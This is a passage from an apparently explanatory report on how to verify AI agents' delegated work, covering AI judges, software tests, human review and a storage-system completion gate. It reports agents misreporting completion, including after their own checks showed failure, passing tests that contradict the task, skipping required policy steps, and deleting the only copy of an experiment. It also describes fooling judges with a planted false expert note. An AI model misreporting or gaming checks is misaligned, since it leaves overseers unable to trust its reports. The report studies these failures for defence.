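The telecom figure may be low because those customers can check their own phones and tell the agent that the problem remains. If so, an independent check discourages false reports as well as catching them. But the figure comes from only 15 cases. Advani also built the phrase list largely around refunds, bookings and orders, so it may have missed claims such as "your data connection is back".

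### How the judges scored

Advani asked each judge whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, then turned the answers into a suspicion score. The study's main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

None of the five judges exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench under any set of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It scored 0.576 when it read the whole conversation and 0.632 when it also had the task's specification and expected actions. When Advani instead removed the agent's closing message, the score rose about as much, to 0.640.

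Simple classifiers did much better. These programs count words and word pairs, and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. They scored 0.83 on tasks outside their training data. On AppWorld, classifiers that counted types of command scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54.

The AppWorld comparison shows less than it appears to, because the judges and the classifiers were predicting different things. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, while the classifiers had learned to predict whether a failing agent would claim success. Every run in the test had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time. It would have scored 0.5, since it had no reason to rank a false success above an admitted failure.

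An agent's output can influence a judge that reads it. On tau2-bench, confident wording inflated the judges' ratings. Regardless of the outcome, they rated conversations in which the agent claimed completion 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than conversations in which it admitted a problem. AppWorld agents write no closing message, but Advani found that judges there treated long sequences of commands as a sign of success, even when the agent had changed nothing.

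Advani also compared the two methods as filters. When each flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best judge caught 13%, and 58% of its flags were correct. However, these figures come from different mixes of cases. They imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample but nearly half of the judge's. Flagging 10% of the judge's sample could therefore catch at most about a fifth of its false successes. In the classifier's mix, about one in ten of the judge's flags would be correct, and it would catch roughly 15% of false successes, still far below the classifier's 72%.

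A trained classifier's advantage depends on judging conversations similar to those it was trained on. When Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the best average score was about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. The study's models are also dated. The AppWorld agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4-Turbo, and the judges included GPT-4o and o3-mini.

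Some of the recorded failures may be grading errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited WebArena, a set of web tasks, in 2026 and found that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected acceptable work in 21.7% of the failures examined. Human annotators make mistakes too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that annotators had marked as successful and rejected eight.

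### Newer judges that read the record

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer judges on long runs that people had labelled step by step. The table shows error rates for three of the judges, calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Software: false passes | Software: false alarms | Terminal: false passes | Terminal: false alarms |
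|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 55% | 2% | about 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 48% | 3% | about 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 17% | 8% | about 50% |

On software tasks, a vendor judged by GPT-5.5 would not be paid for more than half of its correct work, while a delegator relying on Opus 4.6 would pay for two-thirds of the failed work. So the choice of judge could matter as much as the wording of the completion condition.

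Rahman and colleagues summarise the judges' performance with F1, which combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its failure verdicts that are correct. The judges scored between 82% and 88% on the terminal tasks, but a program that called every run a failure would have scored 86%, because three-quarters of those runs had failed.

Training on known failures helped more than using a larger model. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model, on their labelled runs and used it to choose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The success rate was 90.2% with Scout, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro made the choice.

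Judges seem to do better on phone tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best of 30 judges agreed with the reference labels on 88% to 95% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Judges still rejected finished work when the change didn't show on the screen, such as the deletion of an item from a database.

### Judges with access to the system

A judge is more reliable when it has evidence from outside the agent's account, such as the file list that Smyth and colleagues gave their judge. In *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), judges collected their own evidence by searching the web, querying databases and inspecting files. Across 516 runs, this raised F1 from 59% to 72% for GPT-5 mini and from 64% to 77% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Letting the judge take more steps also helped, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

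*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge with stricter rules of evidence. The judge inspects the application, turns the request into a list of requirements, and looks for proof of each one in the files, databases and screens that the agent left behind. It can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge abstains. The table compares it with a judge that uses the same Gemini model but only reads the record of the agent's run.

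| Tasks | Unfinished work passed, reading only | Unfinished work passed, with access | Finished work not passed, with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4% | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| Desktop computer | 27.9% | 13.9% | 28.7% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 5.4% | 40.0% |

Access cut false passes by at least half, and the judge rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports. But it failed to pass much of the finished work, partly because it abstained on 18% to 30% of runs. A contract that treated abstention as failure would therefore count some finished work against the vendor because the judge was uncertain.

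A judge that has access to the work can still defer to someone else's opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to inspect finished work, then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, a judge reversed up to 40% of the verdicts it had previously got right. In most reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge found the right evidence and stated the right conclusion, then adopted the note's verdict.

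An instruction to disregard earlier opinions cut one judge's rate of harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also made it less likely to benefit from a correct note. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success. A delegator could therefore cost an honest vendor its fee by attaching a complaint to the evidence, so neither party should be allowed to add its own verdict to what the judge reads.

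### Panels of judges

Shared mistakes limit the value of a panel, as with the rewarded verifiers described earlier. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and did little or no better than its best member. Even a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than it seemed. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a way to estimate when judges are likely to share a blind spot, and checks risky acceptances against outside evidence.

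Giving an AI judge a different kind of evidence is more useful than having it judge the same evidence again. When Sun and colleagues ran their judge several times on phone tasks, adding a pass that examined images improved its agreement with the reference labels more than repeating the same checks did.

### When the result is right but the procedure was wrong

An agent can also reach the correct end state while breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). For example, an agent might refund the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible. The database looks the same as if the agent had checked, but next time the shortcut could send money to someone who isn't owed any.

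Cao and colleagues reviewed successful runs by three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They used GPT-5 to check whether the agent followed company policy, described it accurately, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. They counted a successful run as corrupt if it failed any of these six requirements.

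| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral had a higher ordinary score than Kimi but a lower score when only clean successes counted.

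The judge seems far more reliable here than in Advani's study. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 airline cases it had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but that check doesn't show how many violations it missed. The judge also had the written policy and the correct solution, and had to identify a specific violation.

Many violations are minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs that had a perfect score on tau2-bench, but some agents had only added up prices without using the required calculator. A contract should therefore name the steps that the vendor must follow to earn its fee, such as an eligibility check before a refund. Other violations are much more serious. Rahman and colleagues describe a run scored as solved in which the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment.

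A judge model has to see an agent's steps to detect that one was skipped. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct customer-service runs and gave a small model only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the model always caught one of these promises but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases.

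### Triage, advice or final verdict

An AI judge is best suited to deciding which completion claims a person should examine. Suppose agents submit 1,000 claims, 70 of them false, and the judge flags 80% of the false claims and 12% of the true ones, roughly the rates Sun and colleagues found on phone tasks. A person then reviews 168 claims instead of 1,000 and can find 56 of the 70 failures. If the judge's verdict were final, the delegator would withhold payment for about 112 finished tasks and still pay for 14 failed ones.

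A judge can also advise the person who decides, as long as it links each finding to a file, database entry or recorded step that the person can open. Without these links, a verdict or confidence score gives the person nothing to check, and Advani's results suggest that it may mostly reflect how confident the agent sounded.

Giving an AI model final authority to judge completion is reasonable only when payments are small and reversible, the model can inspect the result and refer unclear cases to a person, and either side can appeal its verdicts. The risk is greater when the model's approval releases money from escrow, because the payment may be hard to recover.

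The parties also need to know the judge's error rates on work done by the agent they are using. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that error rates measured on one agent cannot in general be applied to another, and recommends auditing a random sample. The contract could require a person to recheck a random sample, including work the judge passed, whenever the vendor changes the agent's model.

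## Software tests and human reviewers as standards of acceptance

A software test avoids some of the weaknesses of an AI judge. It runs the finished program, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work, and anyone can repeat it for almost nothing. Software should therefore be among the easiest kinds of delegated work to verify.

### How a test suite works as a completion condition

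A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, counts a problem as solved only if the agent's code passes two sets of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that tests in the first set fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's change, while those in the second, called regression tests, already pass and must still pass. The first set checks whether the agent fixed the problem, and the regression tests check whether it broke anything else.

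Suppose an online shop charges $5 for delivery but promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more. Its program wrongly charges for delivery on orders of exactly $50, because it gives free delivery only when the total is greater than 50. An agent changes the rule to "greater than 49".

| Order | Correct charge | Old code | Agent's code | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | Free | $5 | Free | Yes, as the failing test |
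| $20.00 | $5 | $5 | $5 | Yes, as a regression test |
| $80.00 | Free | Free | Free | Yes, as a regression test |
| $49.50 | $5 | $5 | Free | No |

The agent's code passes every test, but the shop now loses $5 on each order between $49.01 and $49.99. A test at $49.99 would catch this error, but it wouldn't settle whether the $50 applies to the total before or after a discount code, which the shop may never have considered. A test suite covers only the inputs someone thought to include. A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but only for a property someone wrote down.

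A fix can be correct and pass all the tests but still be poorly written. If the agent pastes the right rule into three separate files, the next person who changes the delivery price has to find all three.

### Faulty tests

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems.

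In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One suite checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. The tests for one problem covered three mathematical bugs, although its description covered only one.

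The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. Even so, it amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Under a contract, faults like these would cost vendors their fee for working code. Three experts screened each problem before the benchmark's release, and a delegator who writes tests for a single job will probably check them less carefully.

Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 public tasks that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Five engineers reviewed each of these and judged 249, or 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A parallel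 review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, but identified this fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

The best models had passed 80.3% of the same tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some of these passes may be incomplete work that lenient tests failed to catch.

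Some passing solutions may come from memory. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter from memory that the tests required but the description did not. New code for a private customer mostly avoids this problem, as long as neither side publishes the tests.

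Before work starts, a delegator can find many unfair tests by asking an engineer who hasn't seen the tests to list what the task description requires. If a test checks for something that isn't on the list, the delegator should remove the test or add the requirement to the description.

### When the agent can see the tests

Tests are weaker evidence when the agent can read them, because it can aim at passing the tests even when the task calls for something else. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task. They told the agents to follow the written task, then counted how often the agents passed the tests anyway, which they could do only by violating the task.

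GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On much simpler programming problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed 2.9%. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so current agents may behave differently.

Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary problems. Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person, which reduced GPT-5's rate on contradictory tests from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

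Hidden tests protect the delegator, but they can be unfair to the vendor if they check requirements missing from the task description. As a reasonable compromise, the contract could state every name, format and behaviour that the tests rely on, and keep only the particular inputs hidden. It should also require some payment when the vendor's agent correctly reports that a test contradicts the task, because otherwise the vendor is paid only if the agent passes a test it should have challenged.

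### What maintainers would accept

Open-source projects have their own acceptance step. A contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer responsible for the project decides whether to merge it into the main code. Maintainers care whether the change works and whether other people will be able to understand and maintain it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared software tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts. METR then examined 15 submissions by hand and judged none ready to merge.

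Four of those 15 submissions had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems with code quality. The core function was still wrong in one of them. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four ready, about a third of the time the original work took. This rough estimate suggests that a fair payment for such work would be part of the full fee.

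Both projects have unusually strict standards, METR used a basic agent with little tuning, and METR's own staff made the judgements. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches people had written.

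The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR measured the models against that figure rather than 100%. A model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

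The gap looks larger when measured by the length of task a model can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but maintainers accepted its work half the time only on tasks that take about 8 minutes.

For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- Core functionality: the patch did not solve the problem, or had bugs.
- Breaking other code: the patch solved the problem but damaged another part of the program.
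- Code quality: the patch was long-winded, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons patches failed varied between models. Where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches would have failed the tests, many of Claude Opus 4's passed them and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

METR does not treat these results as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and the evidence on whether the gap is growing or shrinking is too weak to support a projection to current models.

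The review also differed from normal practice. The maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious, but METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

For its main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 problems, it found only one where maintainers would have accepted a failing patch. The OpenAI audit suggests that unfair tests are more common than this across the benchmark, so the 24-point gap may be somewhat too large. The assumption doesn't affect the finding that maintainers would reject many patches that *passed* the tests.

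A delegator could write both standards into the contract. A patch that fails the tests, leaves the problem unsolved or breaks other code would not count as complete. If the complaint were about quality, the vendor would get a chance to revise the patch, as in the repair period of an ordinary acceptance clause.

### Asking for evidence in advance

A reviewer's job is easier if the agent returns a clear account of what it changed and how it checked the result. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested whether an explicit contract produces such an account. His contracts have four parts:

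- The task: the aim, the limits and the criteria for success.
- The authority: which files the agent may change and which commands it may run.
- The work package: the finished work and the evidence that comes with it.
- The acceptance context: who will review the work, and by what criteria.

The experiment used ten small tasks in a 600-line program, such as fixing a login token that expired at the wrong time. Two Claude models did each task both from an ordinary request, like one a colleague might write, and under an explicit contract. Three AI reviewers then scored each result without knowing which kind of instruction the agent had received. Four extra runs used a fixed report template, bringing the total to 64 runs and 192 reviews.

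| | Ordinary request | Explicit contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of evidence (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Ambiguity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Reviews that accepted the work outright | 86% | 93% |
| Reports listing changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Reports listing the commands the agent ran | 7% | 70% |
| Reports stating known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Average time per run | 33 seconds | 45 seconds |

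Contracts raised the evidence score in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lowered it in none. The rise in outright acceptance was small enough to be due to chance. Contracts increased token use by 13% and helped the weaker model more. No agent described the remaining risks or gave the reviewer a checklist until the template required it, and then all four did. The agents supplied the evidence that the contract named and seldom offered more, so a delegator should name everything the reviewer will need.

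All 64 runs passed hidden checks, and no agent touched a file outside its task. The contracts therefore could not have made the work more correct, and the experiment can't show whether better evidence helps a reviewer catch bad work. In one suggestive case, an agent given an ordinary request reported that it had repaired four failing tests when only two had been failing, and two of the three reviewers noticed.

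The higher evidence scores also warrant some caution, because the contracts told agents to include particular items and the reviewers then rewarded reports that contained them. The reviewers were also AI models from the same family as the agents, and an AI assistant ran the whole study to Schmalbach's design. He says the most important next step is to repeat the study with human reviewers.

### Freelance projects that no test can judge

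Software tests can't measure whether an advertisement looks professional or whether an architect's drawing matches what the client had in mind. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses human judgement for such work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include 3D models, animations, floor plans, data analysis and games. Each comes with the brief, the client's files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633.

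An agent receives a project's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with a professional's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The agent's score, called its automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. Splitting a subjective job into checkable parts, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, can therefore leave out much of what the client is paying for.

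| Date | Best agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November result from Anthropic's published comparisons, which put Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Agents have improved very quickly, but a client who hired the best of these agents would still have good reason to refuse more than half of its projects.

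At launch, many of the failures were obvious. About 18% of deliveries had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A program can check whether a file opens and how long a video runs, so a delegator can return such work before paying anyone to review it. A person has to judge quality, which was poor in 46% of deliveries.

The projects are also easier to judge than much ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents can do a whole digital job.

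The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch sets for its staff. The score measures how much of the rubric the models satisfied, so a manager would not necessarily have accepted 65% of the tasks. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two in the title, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

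### How far reviewers agree

The three evaluators in the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time at launch, but almost all the work they judged was bad. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often evaluators agree on work that is nearly good enough, where most payment disputes would arise. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents deliver more complex work.

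The maintainers in the merge study rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches, all of which the projects had once accepted. Some of these rejections may reflect changed standards or the missing automatic checks. But the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of their objections probably concerned final details.

If each maintainer's verdict were final, a vendor whose work matched those human patches would lose about a third of its fees. If each reviewer accepts such work 68% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of three would accept it only 76% of the time, at three times the cost of review.

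Allowing an appeal to a second reviewer gets more good work accepted than using three reviewers, and it costs less. Good work then passes 90% of the time (1 − 0.32²), and the delegator pays for an average of 1.32 reviews per finished job instead of 3. However, an appeal also raises the share of bad work that is wrongly accepted, from 10% with one reviewer to 19%, for example. Appeals therefore suit work that the delegator can easily correct later.

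A delegator can save money by rejecting good work, so the reviewer should be an outsider who earns the same fee for either verdict. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality.

### What human review costs

Evaluating a project in the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average. Three evaluations would take about 34 minutes and cost $28.50 at $50 an hour, which is 14% of the price of a $200 project. An actual client might need longer, because the evaluators could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version.

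Review also takes up a larger share of the price as the work gets cheaper. The Center for AI Safety normally allowed agents up to $50 in running costs per project, and up to $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. If competition among vendors pushed the price of a $200 project down to $60, the same three reviews would add almost 50% to the cost.

Replacing the evaluators with an AI judge would save most of this money. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files in professional software, and tuned it until its overall acceptance rate on four older agents matched the human rate of 3.3%. On newer models it was far too generous:

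| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

A client who used this judge to accept or reject 100 projects by GPT-5.5 would pay for about 18, although human reviewers would accept only about 6. The judge still ranked the agents almost correctly, so it could help a client choose a vendor.

Judging this work is hard. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the model to discover this. A contract for such work should list the 3D model as a deliverable and require the pictures to be rendered from it.

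AI review is more useful before delivery. The Center for AI Safety had a separate AI critic examine each agent's work and send it back for changes until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This improved the results, though people still made the final decision.

For large batches, a delegator could have people review only a random sample and pay the vendor according to the result. The merge study's adjustment for strict reviewers would make this fairer. The delegator would mix in some work by trusted people, without telling the reviewers which was which. If the reviewers accepted 68% of the trusted work and 51% of the agent's, the vendor would receive 75% of the full price (51 ÷ 68) instead of 51%.

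This needs a large sample of trusted work. With only 47 pieces, as in the merge study, the reviewers' true acceptance rate for trusted work could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. The vendor's fair share would then be between 63% and 93% of the price, a range far too wide to settle a bill.

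## A live trial of checking the system instead of the report

Whether an advertisement looks professional is a matter of judgement, but a program can check whether a file has reached a particular data centre by reading the system where the file should appear. Orzechowski and colleagues, whose completion contracts served earlier as a model of a checkable agreement, tested this approach on a live storage service. An independent program decided when each task was complete, whatever the agent reported.

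The service, Onedata, joins independently operated storage sites so that people can use them as one system. A change at one site takes time to reach the others. The service can therefore accept a request to copy a file and show no errors before any data has arrived.

### One task from contract to verdict

In one of the two tasks, the user asks the agent to "replicate this file to site B, and confirm it arrived". The task then runs as follows:

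1. An operator, which may be a person or a management program, fills in a contract template before the agent sees the task. The completion condition is that the file's byte count at site B equals its original size within 30 seconds.
2. The agent receives the request and five tools. Four let it inspect the service, and one starts a copy.
3. A separate program reads the byte count at site B every three seconds. It cannot change anything, and the agent never sees its readings.
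4. The program returns "Fulfilled" if a reading by the deadline shows the right size, "Violated" if the readings do not show it in time, and "NotDetermined" if too few readings succeed to decide.
5. A gate holds back the agent's completion report until the verdict is Fulfilled.
6. After any other verdict, the system tries to recover, for up to three cycles or about two minutes. If that fails, the task ends as unverified.

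The recovery method depends on the apparent cause. Some models gave the site's ordinary name where the service required an internal identifier, so the service accepted the call but moved no data. The system then runs the agent again with the correct identifier and a new 30-second window. If the agent made a valid request in time, the system waits and checks again. A late success never changes the original verdict.

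### An older standard for the verdicts

The three verdicts come from the *Web Services Agreement Specification (WS-Agreement)*, a standard for automated agreements between providers and users of computing services. StandICT.eu dates its publication to May 2007, but the 2005 draft by Andrieux, Czajkowski and colleagues already contained all three. In that draft, NotDetermined means that nothing has happened yet that would allow an assessment. Orzechowski and colleagues use it when evidence is missing, a situation more likely to cause a payment dispute.

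Andrieux and colleagues also let an agreement place obligations on the customer. For example, someone who submits a computing job may have to supply an input file on time. An agent that uses a storage service is that service's customer, so Orzechowski and colleagues could make the agent the party that owes the result.

In the draft, "Completed" also means only that a service has stopped work, not that the work succeeded. WS-Agreement doesn't specify how to verify a verdict, and the storage trial supplies a method. The verdict can also affect payment. WSAG4J's *WS-Agreement State Model*, which documents software built on the standard, describes issuing a penalty or reward according to the result.

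### Five rules applied to the same runs

Orzechowski and colleagues first ran the copying task without the gate. Seven models attempted it eight times each, and 33 of the 56 runs met the condition. In 19 of the 23 failed runs, the file never arrived, because the agent had requested no copy or had named the wrong target. In the other four, it arrived late.

They then worked out whether the work would have been accepted under each of five rules. They also tested the rules on 56 runs in which they had delayed transfers to site B by 35 seconds, so that no agent could meet the deadline.

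| Rule for accepting the task | Missed runs accepted, of 23 | Good runs not accepted, of 33 | Delayed runs accepted, of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports completion | 21 | 9 | 37 |
| No call fails and no health alarm sounds | 14 | 1 | 47 |
| An AI judge approves the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| One reading of the storage, when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

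The last row contains only zeros because that rule defines the correct answer.

If payment had depended on self-reports, a delegator would have paid for 21 failures, and vendors would have lost the fee for nine successes that their agents never reported. Monitoring calls and alarms did worst when transfers were slow, because every part of the service was working normally.

The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted none of the 23 ordinary failures and one of the 56 delayed runs. But it also refused most of the good work, as some of the stricter judges did in other studies. In four of those 20 refusals, the software could not interpret the judge's answer.

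Reading the storage once led to only one mistake, so for copying, most of the improvement came from checking the storage itself. Continued monitoring added little.

### What agents checked before reporting

Telling an agent to check its work before reporting would have made almost no difference, because agents had already checked something in 20 of the 21 false reports:

- In six runs, the agent's own reading showed nothing at site B, and it reported success anyway.
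- In five, it took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof of arrival, while site B still held zero bytes.
- In five, the file did arrive, but after the deadline. (The paper's separate analysis of deadlines counts four late arrivals.)
- In four, it read the total size of the folder and mistook that for the size of the file.
- In one, it checked nothing.

The job status or the folder total could have satisfied a contract that required "evidence of completion". A contract has to specify which reading counts, such as the byte count of a particular file at a particular site.

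### Why deletion is harder to confirm

The other task was to delete a file from everywhere. It counted as complete when the file's path was gone and no site held any of its data. Of 56 runs, 40 met this condition.

Self-reports passed 12 of the 16 failures, and monitoring calls and alarms passed 11. The AI judge passed none of the failures, but it also passed none of the 40 successes, returning NotDetermined for 35 of them. A single reading of the storage, which had worked well for copying, passed 9 failures.

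Orzechowski and colleagues do not explain this difference, but the two conditions suggest a reason. A program can confirm a copy by finding the right number of bytes in one place, but to confirm a deletion it has to establish that nothing remains at any site. A path can disappear while the data is still there, so an early reading may make the deletion look more complete than it is. The documentation for Ceph, another storage system, describes this behaviour. Ceph first marks a file as deleted and removes its data later, because removing everything at once would slow the user down.

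The same problem could affect the subscription agent. An account page may show "cancelled" while a payment is still scheduled, so the card statement is better evidence.

### Setting a fair deadline

The researchers also scored the 56 ordinary copying runs against other deadlines. The published results give these totals:

| Deadline | Runs that met it, of 56 |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 15 |
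| 25 seconds | 24 |
| 30 seconds | 33 |
| 35 seconds | 35 |
| 40 seconds | 36 |

With a 10-second deadline, every run would have failed, even those in which the agent did everything right, because the storage service was too slow. Extending the deadline from 30 to 40 seconds would have let only three more runs pass, since most of the remaining files were never going to arrive. A delegator can find a reasonable deadline by timing the service on correct requests before signing the contract.

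Even with a fair deadline, the work may be finished before anyone can prove it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore measures separately whether the goal was true at the deadline and whether the available evidence certified it by then. In the storage trial, the verdict depends on the readings, so the vendor bears the risk that the evidence arrives late. The parties could instead set a later deadline for the evidence, provided the evidence has a reliable timestamp showing when the work took effect.

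A vendor may also argue that the service caused the delay. The trial offers some evidence that a program can settle such disputes. In 37 of the 55 deliberately delayed runs that the researchers could assess, the agent had made a valid request, and the program correctly attributed the delay to the service. In the other 18, the agent had made no valid request, so nobody could tell from the records whether the service would also have been late.

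Ordinary failures were less clear. The researchers judged 39 of them without seeing the program's answer and agreed with it in 28, or 72%. That rate may be good enough for choosing between waiting and trying again, where a mistake wastes some time, but is too low for deciding who owes damages.

### Results with the gate in place

Orzechowski and colleagues then ran the copying task another 112 times with the gate, half of them with the added delay. The gate accepted all 56 ordinary runs and 53 of the delayed ones as complete. The other three ended as unverified, so the user received no false confirmation.

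Later readings contradicted none of the 109, which puts the true rate of contradiction below about 3.4% with 95% confidence. All 50 deletion runs also passed without later contradiction, but with fewer runs the upper limit is 7.1%. The later readings used the same condition as the original verdict, so they show that the results lasted but could not reveal a fault the condition did not cover.

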